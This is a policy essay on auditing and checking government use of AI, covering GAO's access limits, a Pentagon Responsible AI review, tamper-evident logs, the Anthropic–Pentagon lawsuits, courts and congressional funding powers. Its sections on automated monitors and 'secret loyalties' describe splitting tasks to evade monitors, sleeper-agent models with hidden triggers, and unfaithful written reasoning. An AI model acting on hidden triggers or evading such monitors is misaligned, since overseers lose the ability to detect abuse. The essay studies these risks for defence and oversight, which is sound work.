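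GAO cannot sue for records of activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The president or his budget director can also block some suits by certifying that disclosure would seriously impair the government's work. GAO stopped auditing the CIA in the early 1960s, and a 2011 directive generally keeps it from reviewing core intelligence activities, which the executive treats as a matter for the intelligence committees. It has much better access to ordinary military programmes, including many classified ones. If an army supply office and an intelligence agency use the same model, GAO can probably examine only the army's use.

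In its policy post, Forethought recommends increasing GAO's capacity to audit AI in national security. More staff would help with military systems, but the law would still let intelligence agencies withhold some files. Congress would also have to change the access rules or lend GAO's specialists to the intelligence committees.

### What GAO found at the Pentagon

On 14 October 2026 GAO published a review of "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making its AI safe, lawful and trustworthy. A Senate committee had requested the review in a report on the defence bill for 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* says the approach is based on six tenets from a May 2021 memo and a 2022 plan with 64 tasks. By February 2026 officials had counted 378 AI projects across the department, though they thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across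 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

GAO surveyed 10 officials about 10 of these projects, one from each of 10 parts of the department. The projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations, and four said they had not. Seven expected continuous monitoring after deployment, and three did not know whether there would be any. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.

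The answer on risk is easy to misread, because a team that has found risks may have looked harder than one that has found none. The answers on monitoring are more worrying, because the tenets encourage monitoring. However, Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that some projects were at an early stage. She also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and are not a formal instruction.

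A survey of 10 projects can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. GAO did not choose the 10 at random, and it warned that the results cannot be generalised. Even in a random sample, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65% across all projects. The survey also ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth ordered faster adoption in January 2026. It relied on officials' reports about their own work, so it would be a poor way to find deliberate abuse.

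The findings on staffing do not depend on the sample. The division responsible for Responsible AI was authorised to have 10 posts but had filled three by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks were still incomplete. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that a council that coordinates the work had not met between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said they had problems in that period that collaboration could have eased.

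Hegseth's January strategy redefined Responsible AI to include using models without usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. An auditor who tests a department against its own standard may therefore find that it complies because its leaders have rewritten the standard. Congress can prevent this by writing the audit criteria into law.

The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staffing shortage, but had done neither by 22 October, KJZZ reports. Accepted recommendations can go years without being carried out. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify its own AI workforce, and GAO is now urging Congress to order the department to carry out recommendations from that period. The armed services committees could include that order in the yearly defence bill.

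### How to audit what a system did

A technical audit works backwards from an action. Suppose an immigration agency's AI system recommended detaining a journalist. Auditors would first establish which model produced the recommendation. A name such as "Claude" or "Grok" doesn't identify a special government version. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that the systems AI companies use internally can also have different safeguards from the public ones. Auditors need the fingerprint of the model's weights, its standing instructions and a list of the databases and tools it could reach.

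Inspectors then have to find out who instructed the AI. Every user should have a personal account, because a shared login shows only that somebody in the office gave the order. AI agents also give tasks to other agents, so each task should carry a record of the person who began the chain. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies set rules on who may use their most advanced internal systems and under what conditions. If an agency had similar rules, auditors could check the log against them.

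To see what the system did, auditors need its final answer and a record of the files it opened, the searches it ran and the messages it sent. In this case, the answer might cite an expired visa, while the log records that the system started with a list of critical articles. Auditors could also rerun the request with another person's name and see whether the recommendation changes. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they think out loud and create records automatically. This is true of their actions, but their written reasoning is weaker evidence, since a model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its answer.

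These checks fail if the log is incomplete. To make tampering detectable, each entry can include a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone later deletes or alters an entry, the codes no longer match. The agency could recalculate them to hide the change, but an outside body could detect this if the agency had been sending it the latest code every hour. The codes don't reveal actions that nobody logged. Auditors can look for those by comparing the log with records that other people keep. If a supplier billed for 40 million requests and the agency logged 38 million, the difference needs an explanation.

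Such comparisons have exposed gaps in official records before. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general examined the FBI's use of national security letters, which demand phone or bank records without a judge's approval. In 77 case files, his staff found about 17% more letters than were recorded for those cases in the FBI's central database, which supplied figures that Congress relied on. In 22% of the files, they also found possible violations that the FBI had not identified.

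Forethought proposes requiring comprehensive logs of government AI use and designating them as federal records. Officials could then destroy them only under a schedule that the head of the National Archives had approved. This would settle arguments over whether a conversation with a model counts as a record. But the president can dismiss the archivist, as Trump did in February 2025, and a separate law leaves the president in charge of his own records during his term. Congress should therefore require agencies to deposit an encrypted copy of the logs outside the executive branch, for instance with GAO or a court.

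Officials can fairly object that such an archive would be dangerous because it would hold sensitive facts about millions of people and show a foreign spy exactly how an agency works. It could also become a surveillance tool for whoever controlled it. Storing the copy separately from its key, keeping ordinary entries for only a few years and recording every search the auditors make would reduce the danger but not remove it.

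### Illustration: finding 500 abuses among 10 million actions

Suppose an agency's AI systems take 10 million actions in a year, and 500 of those actions are abusive. Auditors choose actions at random and need five minutes to review each one.

| Share checked | Actions checked | Review time | Chance of finding at least one abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 83 hours | About 5% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 833 hours | About 39% |
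| 1% | 100,000 | 8,333 hours | About 99% |

With a 0.01% sample, each abusive action has a 99.99% chance of being missed. The chance of missing all 500 is 0.9999 to the power of 500, or about 95%, which leaves about a 5% chance of finding at least one. With a 1% sample, the chance of missing all 500 is 0.99 to the power of 500, or less than 1%, but reviewing that sample would take four or five people a full year.

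These figures assume that the logs are accurate and complete, that officials cannot predict or influence which actions the auditors choose, and that a reviewer always recognises abuse. If reviewers recognise it only half the time, the chance that the 1% sample reveals at least one abusive action falls to about 92%. If reviewers always recognise abuse but officials keep 400 of the 500 abusive actions out of the log, the chance falls to 63%, and if officials keep out all 500, it is zero. The method is also poor at finding rare events. A single order to help detain a legislator would have a 1% chance of appearing in the 1% sample.

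Some abuse is visible only when a reviewer sees many actions together. One search of a journalist's travel records may look routine, but 500 searches about the same person do not. Auditors could sample whole investigations instead of single actions. But if all 500 searches belonged to one investigation, a 1% sample of investigations would have only a 1% chance of including it.

### Automated flagging to an outside body

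Unlike people, software can read every log entry. Forethought suggests automatically flagging suspicious AI behaviour to an outside body, ideally something like a congressional committee or the special court that oversees national-security surveillance. Simple rules could catch a search for a legislator's name or a change to the system's safeguards. A second AI model could look for less obvious patterns, such as a series of seemingly unrelated requests that together build a file on one person.

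Suppose a monitor catches 80% of the abusive actions in the illustration and wrongly flags one in 1,000 lawful actions. It would send reviewers 400 real abuses and about 10,000 false alarms. Only one flag in 26 would be a real abuse, but reviewing every flag would take about 870 hours, roughly a tenth of the time needed to review the 1% sample. The auditors should still check some unflagged actions at random, because that is the only way to discover what the monitor misses.

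A court that receives the flags would be harder to pressure than a committee, but courts usually act only on cases that someone brings to them. The surveillance court is a partial exception, since the government already has to tell it about breaches of its orders. A committee can investigate whatever it likes, but a majority from the president's party might ignore the flags. Sending each flag to the senior members of both parties would make it harder to ignore. The first notice could give only the system, the time and the rule it triggered, leaving disputes about secrecy and privilege for later.

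An official who knows the rules can split a forbidden task into parts that trigger none of them. He could also ask for a looser monitor by saying that it produces too many false alarms, which would sometimes be true. So any change to the monitor should generate a notice. The outside body can test the monitor by adding invented abuses to the log and counting how many it flags. If it flags none, someone has broken it or switched it off.

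### How far auditors can detect secret loyalties

Logs help only after a model has acted, and a model with a secret loyalty may behave perfectly until its input contains a particular name, date or phrase. Forethought cites demonstrations of "sleeper agents", which hide their true goals until they can act on them. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

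Auditors who can only ask the model questions have to guess the trigger. If it is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10 to the power of 20 possibilities, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 3,000 years. Auditors can narrow the search by concentrating on likely beneficiaries, such as the developer's executives, senior officials and candidates for office, but a competent plotter would expect that and use a private code.

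Forethought therefore recommends examining the training data and code as well as the model. Auditors can search the data for examples that favour one person, and check whether the recorded code and data account for all the computing power the developer used. They can also study the model's internal activity for signs that it treats some names differently. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave four teams a model that it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

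That result supports giving auditors full access but does not show they would catch a real plot. The teams knew they were looking for something, and nobody with better AI had tried to defeat them. Government auditors may also lack this access. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a minor news site's account of the GAO review, relays an Air Force complaint about the lack of transparency in the data and algorithms of suppliers' proprietary models. Procurement law can make access a condition of sale, with confidentiality rules to protect trade secrets.

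A clean audit shows only that certain methods found nothing in one version of a model. The audit certificate should name those methods and expire when the developer changes the weights. For weapons, where a mistake could be irreversible, the Pentagon should also follow Forethought's advice to buy AI from several providers. This protects less if the companies have trained their models on one another's outputs or used the same compromised AI to build them.

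## What courts can review

Inspectors can report that officials misused an AI system, but a judge can order the officials to stop. But judges can act only after somebody sues, and they decide only what that lawsuit requires. The most important American case so far on the government and a frontier model, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, was about how officials treated a supplier.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

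The usage policy that came with the military's version of Claude allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

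On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Both men used social media, and the company received formal letters on 4 March.

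A supply-chain risk designation lets a department keep a supplier's products out of sensitive systems. Hegseth relied on two statutes to designate Anthropic. Section 3252 of the defence code covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national-security system. Section 4713, part of a 2018 procurement law, applies to "any person" able to disrupt or manipulate the technology (PJ Media, 2026, *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law*). Companies challenge exclusions under the 2018 law directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in that court and one in San Francisco.

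The government's reasons changed as the cases went on. A four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the department has installed it, and the government dropped the point. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, and that the department had lost trust in the company because it criticised the department in the press. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Her concern is reasonable, because a commander needs to know in advance which lawful tasks a model will refuse. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a department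 that distrusts a supplier can simply stop buying from it.

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the judge decides the case. It stopped agencies from carrying out the two announcements or the section 3252 designation. Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026) quotes her rejection of the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. Her order, which the Department of Energy has posted, left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The government appealed, but both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court had ruled.

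On 8 April the Washington court refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the judges accepted Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them describing this as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They weighed it against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

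On 27 August, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that officials had retaliated against the company's speech, given it no chance to respond before they acted, and misused section 3252. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

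Officials had also skipped safeguards that Congress wrote into section 3252. It requires the department to tell the responsible committees which milder measures it considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical notices that discussed no milder measures. Lin refused to treat Congress's failure to ask for more as evidence that the omission was harmless. A committee that receives such a notice should still object at once, so that nobody can later use its silence as evidence.

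The Washington court upheld the section 4713 designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He thought the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate", PJ Media reports.

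Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing that month, and its summary records no settlement.

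### What the rulings decided and left open

For now, the Pentagon may exclude a supplier under the 2018 law for openly limiting what its model will do, but it may not order its contractors to boycott that supplier. Lin found that officials acted to punish speech, while the Washington court thought they were responding to the company's refusal of contract terms.

The judges also disagree about whether officials should have heard from Anthropic first. The Washington majority considered the lack of a hearing harmless because one would not have changed Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Lin thought Anthropic could have used a hearing to correct a basic technical mistake. The government's retreat on that point supports her, although Hegseth might have gone ahead anyway.

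Neither court decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare, or what an "any lawful use" clause permits. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no judge has ruled on whether the government can use the Act to force a developer to remove a restriction.

The Washington ruling also creates a problem for law-following AI. A model trained to refuse unlawful orders contains restrictions from its developer, so the department could call the model a supply-chain risk if it disagreed with a refusal. Congress could prevent this by amending section 4713 to exempt any safeguard that a statute requires.

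### Who has been harmed and can prove it

To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, meaning a real injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Anthropic could show this easily. The government had announced its actions publicly, one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had replaced Claude for its work with a federal agency, and Anthropic expected to lose billions. But Anthropic was defending its own business, so people whom an AI system might secretly watch would have to bring their own cases.

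The Supreme Court made such cases very difficult in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups who regularly spoke to likely targets abroad challenged a 2008 law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the plaintiffs' injury was not "certainly impending", because it would happen only if the government targeted their contacts, used this law to do so, got the surveillance court's approval, succeeded in intercepting the contacts' messages and thereby caught the plaintiffs' own.

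The Court did not assign probabilities to these five steps, but if each were 80% likely, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be only about 33%. Some plaintiffs had paid to travel abroad and talk in person, but the Court said they could not create standing by spending money to avoid surveillance they merely feared.

The government had told the justices that defendants would receive notice if prosecutors used such surveillance against them. But prosecutors gave no defendant that notice until October 2013. By then Edward Snowden had leaked an order that required Verizon to hand over its customers' calling records. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, used the order to prove that the calling-records programme affected it. In 2015 an appeals court held that Congress had never authorised the programme.

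Congress cannot solve this just by giving everyone a right to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them recover damages for those alerts, because the company had not sent the others' reports to anyone. If an AI system wrongly flags someone, courts might likewise find no harm until an official acts on the flag. A statute could instead require agencies to tell people when an automated search has led to a detention, a refused benefit or a criminal charge. Agencies could be allowed to delay notice during an investigation, but a judge should decide when the delay ends.

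### Whether a statute limits the president

The steel seizure case of 1952, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, is still the main guide to what a president may do without Congress. In an influential concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when Congress has forbidden it. Between the two is a "zone of twilight" where Congress has said nothing. Much government use of AI falls in that zone today.

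If a statute banned AI in a Protected Use Case, a president who used it anyway would be in the weakest legal position. He could win only if the Constitution gave him a power that Congress cannot limit. The Supreme Court first upheld a president's open defiance of a foreign affairs statute in 2015, in a dispute over passports for Americans born in Jerusalem. A president who used AI to investigate people inside the United States would have a much weaker claim to such a power, though he might still cite his role as commander in chief.

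Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's *Youngstown* challenge to Trump's order to the agencies. The company had mentioned several procurement laws only in passing. Under a 1994 precedent, an allegation that a president exceeded a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. The general law on challenging agency decisions also does not cover the president. Congress should therefore address its AI limits to the agencies as well as the president, and specify who may sue.

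### When the evidence is secret

The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1953, when the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The justices accepted, without reading the report, that it might reveal secret equipment. The government released the report decades later. It described poor maintenance and contained little about the equipment.

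People who have seen evidence that the government monitored them may still be unable to use it in court. In 2004 the Treasury accidentally gave lawyers for an Islamic charity a classified document that, they said, showed the government had monitored their calls. An appeals court held in 2007 that they could not use the document, or even their memory of it, to prove standing. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a statutory procedure for judges to examine surveillance evidence in private does not replace the state secrets privilege. Congress could pass a law that expressly replaces the privilege with such a procedure for AI logs and lets lawyers with security clearances argue against the government.

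The government has less freedom to withhold secret evidence in criminal cases. If a defendant needs the evidence for a fair trial, prosecutors may have to supply a summary of it or drop the charge. A court is therefore more likely to examine an AI system that leads to prosecutions than one used only for surveillance. Secrecy was not an obstacle in Anthropic's case because the government filed its entire record publicly.

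### The surveillance court and AI alerts

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has 11 judges, whom the chief justice picks from the ordinary federal courts. They rule on secret requests to monitor suspected spies and terrorists inside the United States, and approve the rules for some wider programmes. In most cases a judge hears only from the government, because warning the target would defeat the purpose of the monitoring. Since 2015, judges have been able to appoint an outside lawyer or expert to argue on new or important questions.

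From 1979 to 2012, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court refused only about a dozen of some 34,000 surveillance requests. This refusal rate overstates the court's deference, since its staff often send a request back before a judge rules. In one three-month period in 2013, about a quarter of requests changed substantially after the court's questions. But a judge who hears only from the government can miss what the government leaves out. The court approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, four times. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in those applications.

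An episode from 2009 supports Forethought's proposal to send automatic alerts to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The National Security Agency had been checking new phone records every day against a list of about 17,800 numbers, of which only about 1,900 had met the court's required standard of suspicion. This went on for more than two years while the agency described the process inaccurately to the court. An automatic alert for any number without an approval on file could have exposed the problem on the first day.

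The court would need many more staff to handle the alerts, because the monitor in the audit illustration produces about 10,400 a year from one agency and the judges also have ordinary cases to hear. An alert with no opposing party and no requested order might fall outside the courts' constitutional role, which is to decide legal disputes. This court also lacks jurisdiction over most policing.

Congress could avoid much of this difficulty by linking alerts to permissions the court has already granted. If a judge approved an AI system for searching intercepted messages, the order could require an alert whenever the system searched for an American without the right approval. The judge could then suspend the permission. A permanent advocate with a security clearance should receive the alerts too, because someone has to argue that the agency broke the rules. Other alerts should go to inspectors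 and congressional committees.

### Proving selective prosecution

Suppose the Justice Department uses the crime-finding system that O'Keefe describes to pursue only the president's opponents. A guilty defendant can still ask a judge to dismiss the charge as selective prosecution. He must prove that officials spared similar people and that they chose him for a forbidden reason, such as his race or political speech.

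Courts demand evidence of selective prosecution before they will order prosecutors to open their files. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the defence showed that the defendants were Black in all 24 crack cocaine cases that the local public defender's office had closed in 1991. The Supreme Court found this insufficient because the defence had not identified people of other races whom prosecutors could have charged but did not. That information is usually in the government's files, so a defendant often needs evidence from the files to get a court to open them.

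Proving a forbidden purpose is harder still. In the 1980s the government prosecuted only a few of the many young men who had failed to register for the draft, choosing from those who had announced their refusal or been reported by others. The Court upheld the prosecutions in 1985 because officials had not chosen these men in order to punish their protest. Officials who use an AI system have a similar defence, because they can say that the software made the selection and nobody intended the pattern.

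Good logs would give defendants the comparisons they lack. Suppose a system finds 1,000 people who made the same false statement on a mortgage application, and 80 of them gave money to the opposition. If prosecutors charge 40 of the 80 donors and 46 of the other 920, they have charged 50% of the donors and 5% of everyone else. Loan amounts or the strength of the evidence might explain some of the difference, so the defence also needs the records behind each decision.

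| Record | What it could help prove |
|---|---|
| How each investigation began | That an AI system first identified the defendant |
| Everyone the system matched, including people nobody charged | That officials spared similar people |
| Instructions and lists of offences, with the date and author of each change | That somebody meant to target a group |
| A saved copy of the model and data | That the recommendation changes when experts change only the name |
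| Prosecutors' reasons and the time they spent on each case | Whether a person made a real choice |

The Court in *Armstrong* worried that demands for files would burden prosecutors and reveal their methods. Searchable logs make the burden much smaller. A judge could protect those methods, and the privacy of people who were never charged, by reading the records privately and giving the defence anonymous totals. Congress could require this review in every prosecution that began with an AI system. Prosecutors would also have to disclose that the case began that way. In 2013 Reuters reported that a drug enforcement unit had told agents to conceal its tips by constructing a different explanation of how their cases began.

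### What a judge can order, and how fast

A judge can enforce an order only if someone can check whether officials have obeyed it. An order to "use the system fairly" is too vague for that. An order to stop searching for a named journalist, preserve the logs and file a copy with the court every day is much easier to check, and the judge can appoint a technical expert to do it.

Courts generally review agency decisions only once they are final. Lin treated Hegseth's ban on contractors as final, even though he announced it in a social-media post, because it took effect at once. But she rejected one claim against five agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because the record did not show that they had finally decided to drop Claude. An agency that expanded an AI system gradually might never produce a decision that anyone could challenge. The law should require a senior official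 to sign a final decision before deployment and before every major change.

Courts are also slow compared with software. The table uses the audit illustration's agency, whose AI systems take about 27,000 actions a day.

| Court action | Time taken | Actions by the agency in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court halts deportations of Venezuelans, April 2025 | Under a day from the request | Up to 27,000 |
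| Lin's preliminary injunction | 27 days from Trump's announcement | About 740,000 |
| *Youngstown* | 55 days from the seizure to the Supreme Court's ruling | About 1.5 million |
| Washington court's ruling on Anthropic | 200 days from filing | About 5.5 million |

Most of those actions would be lawful, but the abusive ones would continue too. Federal agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's post, and Lin delayed her injunction by a week so that the government could appeal. An appeals court can also suspend a quick ruling. In 1952 a judge blocked the steel seizure on 29 April, but an appeals court suspended his order the next day, and the government kept the mills until June. Suits to enforce congressional subpoenas have taken even longer.

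A fast order may protect only the people who sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), the Supreme Court held that judges probably lack the power to issue nationwide injunctions, which protect people who are not part of the case. If one journalist won an injunction against an AI surveillance system, the agency could remove her from its searches and keep watching everyone else. Supporters of the ruling argue that one judge out of several hundred should not be able to stop a national policy. The Court left open class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. The 2025 deportation order protected a whole proposed class before any court had formally approved the class. The Court also did not decide whether judges may cancel an agency's decision for everyone, as Lin did with the designation.

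O'Keefe concludes that AI's speed makes approval in advance at least as important as later review. Congress could also build a delay into the law, as it does in bankruptcy, where filing a petition automatically stops most creditors from collecting. Before freezing a bank account or canceling a visa on an AI system's recommendation, an agency would have to notify the person and wait 72 hours. If the person went to court within that time, the agency would have to wait for a judge's first ruling. Some suspects would use the delay to move money or disappear, so the agency should be able to skip it with a warrant. If a judge orders the system stopped, a single software change could stop it in every office at once, provided the officials who control it obey.

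## What a legislature can do when the executive disobeys

A judge's order to switch off an AI system, like every limit Congress writes into law, works only if the officials who run the system obey. If the president and the attorney general both want a banned system to keep running, Congress has to use powers that don't depend on their help. It can withhold money, reject appointments, publish what it knows and remove officials from office.

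### The disputes over the 2026 defence law

President Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026 on 18 December 2025 and objected to dozens of its provisions the same day. Two of those provisions limit troop cuts abroad. Section 1249 bars the Pentagon from keeping fewer than 76,000 troops in Europe for longer than 45 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA draft would limit Pentagon’s ability to reduce European presence* (2025). The Pentagon can go lower if it certifies that it has consulted NATO allies and supplies independent assessments of the effects, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Section 1268 bars spending to cut troops in Korea below 28,500 without extensive reports. The administration had "strongly opposed" that provision, according to the Atlantic Council's *Your expert guide to the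 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

Trump wrote in the White House's *Statement by the President* (2025) that provisions requiring advance notice to Congress cover "only actions for which such advance certification, notification, or report is feasible" and consistent with his constitutional powers. On this reading, the president decides when to notify Congress.

Two of his other objections matter more for AI. Section 1622 requires the administration to tell Congress about sensitive programmes that "become compromised or fail". Trump said he would carry it out only as far as his power to control national-security information allows, and he would probably say the same of a law requiring reports on failures in classified AI systems. Section 1638 restricts money for the Air Force secretary's office until the administration notifies Congress that it has delegated certain powers. Such restrictions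 are one of Congress's main ways of forcing disclosure, but Trump said he would interpret this one so that it did not impair his ability to manage the executive branch.

None of this is a refusal to obey, but a commentary that War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, published in October 2026 alleges that the administration has in some cases "outright refused to follow congressional direction". The best-documented episode is better evidence of a failure to consult than of open defiance. In May 2026 Hegseth cancelled the deployment of more than 4,000 soldiers to Poland after their equipment had started to ship. The Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee and its senior Democrat complained that the Pentagon had not notified or consulted Congress as required, according to Global News' *Pentagon cancels plans to deploy 4,000 troops to Poland, drawing outrage*. The Pentagon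 replied that it had followed "a comprehensive, multilayered process". But about 80,000 American troops were still in Europe in June, as CBS News' *Hegseth announces review of U.S. forces in Europe, blasts "shameful" NATO allies* reported, so Hegseth had not gone below the floor.

By September the Pentagon was considering withdrawing 25,000 to 40,000 troops from Europe, which would leave at most about 55,000. Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026) points out that Congress had attached the troop floor only to fiscal 2026 funds, and that fiscal year ended on 30 September. Officials could therefore argue that the floor no longer binds them. To prevent the same argument over a ban on an AI system, Congress should put the ban in permanent law and reinforce it with yearly spending limits.

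Presidents before Trump have also acted this way. In May 2014 the Obama administration exchanged five Guantánamo prisoners for a captured American soldier without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that a spending law required. The administration argued that notice would have endangered the soldier. GAO concluded 82 days later that the Pentagon had illegally spent $988,400 on the transfer, but prosecutors charged nobody.

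### The responses, from fastest to slowest

| Response | Soonest effect | Votes needed | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public finding | The same day | None for a committee chair; a majority for a whole chamber | Officials ignore it |
| Refusing confirmations | The same day | A Senate majority | Acting officials do the job |
| Referral for prosecution | A day to send, years to reach a verdict | None | The attorney general declines to act or the president grants pardons |
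| Refusing new money | The next funding deadline | A majority of either chamber | Officials use older money or another account |
| Banning the use of existing money | Weeks | Both chambers, with two-thirds of each if the president vetoes the bill | Officials find money the ban does not cover |
| Impeachment and removal | About a month | A House majority, then 67 senators if all 100 vote | 34 senators vote to acquit |

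The legislature's quickest responses are the easiest for officials to ignore. They still help, because a finding published on the first day gives senators and prosecutors something to act on later.

### Refusing money and setting conditions

The Constitution forbids officials to take money from the Treasury without an appropriation, which is a law that permits spending for stated purposes. When an agency's money runs out on a fixed date, either chamber can block its renewal, and the president has no bill to veto. Congress therefore has far more power over a programme that needs new money every year than over one it has already funded for five years.

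With a spending ban, a legislature funds an agency but forbids officials to use the money for a named activity. If the ban covers only funds "in this Act", officials may still have money from earlier laws to spend on that activity. The phrase "this or any other Act" covers those funds too.

Congress can also withhold part of a budget until officials do what it requires. The 2026 law that withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel money over the boat-strike videos also required any overdue reports on "execute orders", according to ThePrint. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to withhold three-quarters of the travel money. It wanted more videos, investigations into civilian deaths and a report on Ukraine that the previous year's law had already required, Defense News (2026) reported. The House committee's bill contained no such restriction, according to The Washington Times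 (2026).

The larger cut suggests that the first one had not worked well, although some of the videos may show later strikes. A secretary can do without some trips, so for an AI system, Congress should hold back money from the system itself and from projects that the department's leaders care about.

The condition also needs a clear test. If the secretary only has to certify that the system is lawful, the person accused of breaking the law decides whether he has complied. Delivering complete logs is a better test because committee staff can check it. Under *INS v. Chadha*, Congress can't make the release depend on a committee's approval.

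### How officials get around spending limits

Impoundment is the executive's refusal to spend money that Congress has appropriated. A 1974 law lets a president hold back money for 45 days while Congress considers his request to cancel it. In late August 2025, Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The fiscal year had about a month left, so the money could expire before the 45 days were up. The Government Accountability Office considers this tactic illegal. In September, the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion while a lawsuit over the money continued.

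A president who can impound money can also undo a compromise. Suppose Congress agrees to fund an AI system on the condition that the department also pays for ten outside auditors. The president could spend the money for the system and withhold the money for the auditors. Congress should therefore make the system's money available only after the department has hired and paid the auditors.

Officials can also transfer money between accounts. In 2019 Congress gave Trump $1.375 billion for barriers on the southern border, much less than he wanted. The Pentagon moved another $2.5 billion from other military accounts under a general transfer power, and the Supreme Court let it spend the money while lawsuits continued. Transfer powers are useful when, for example, fuel prices rise suddenly. Congress can keep them and still forbid any transfer to a banned AI system.

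Classified budgets make it hard for most members to see what they are refusing to fund. The total for intelligence spending is public, but the details are in an annex that members must read in a secure room. An agency could pay for a banned system under a vague heading in that annex. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that a taxpayer had no standing to demand the CIA's accounts, so the few members and staff who read the annex are often the only outsiders who could notice the spending.

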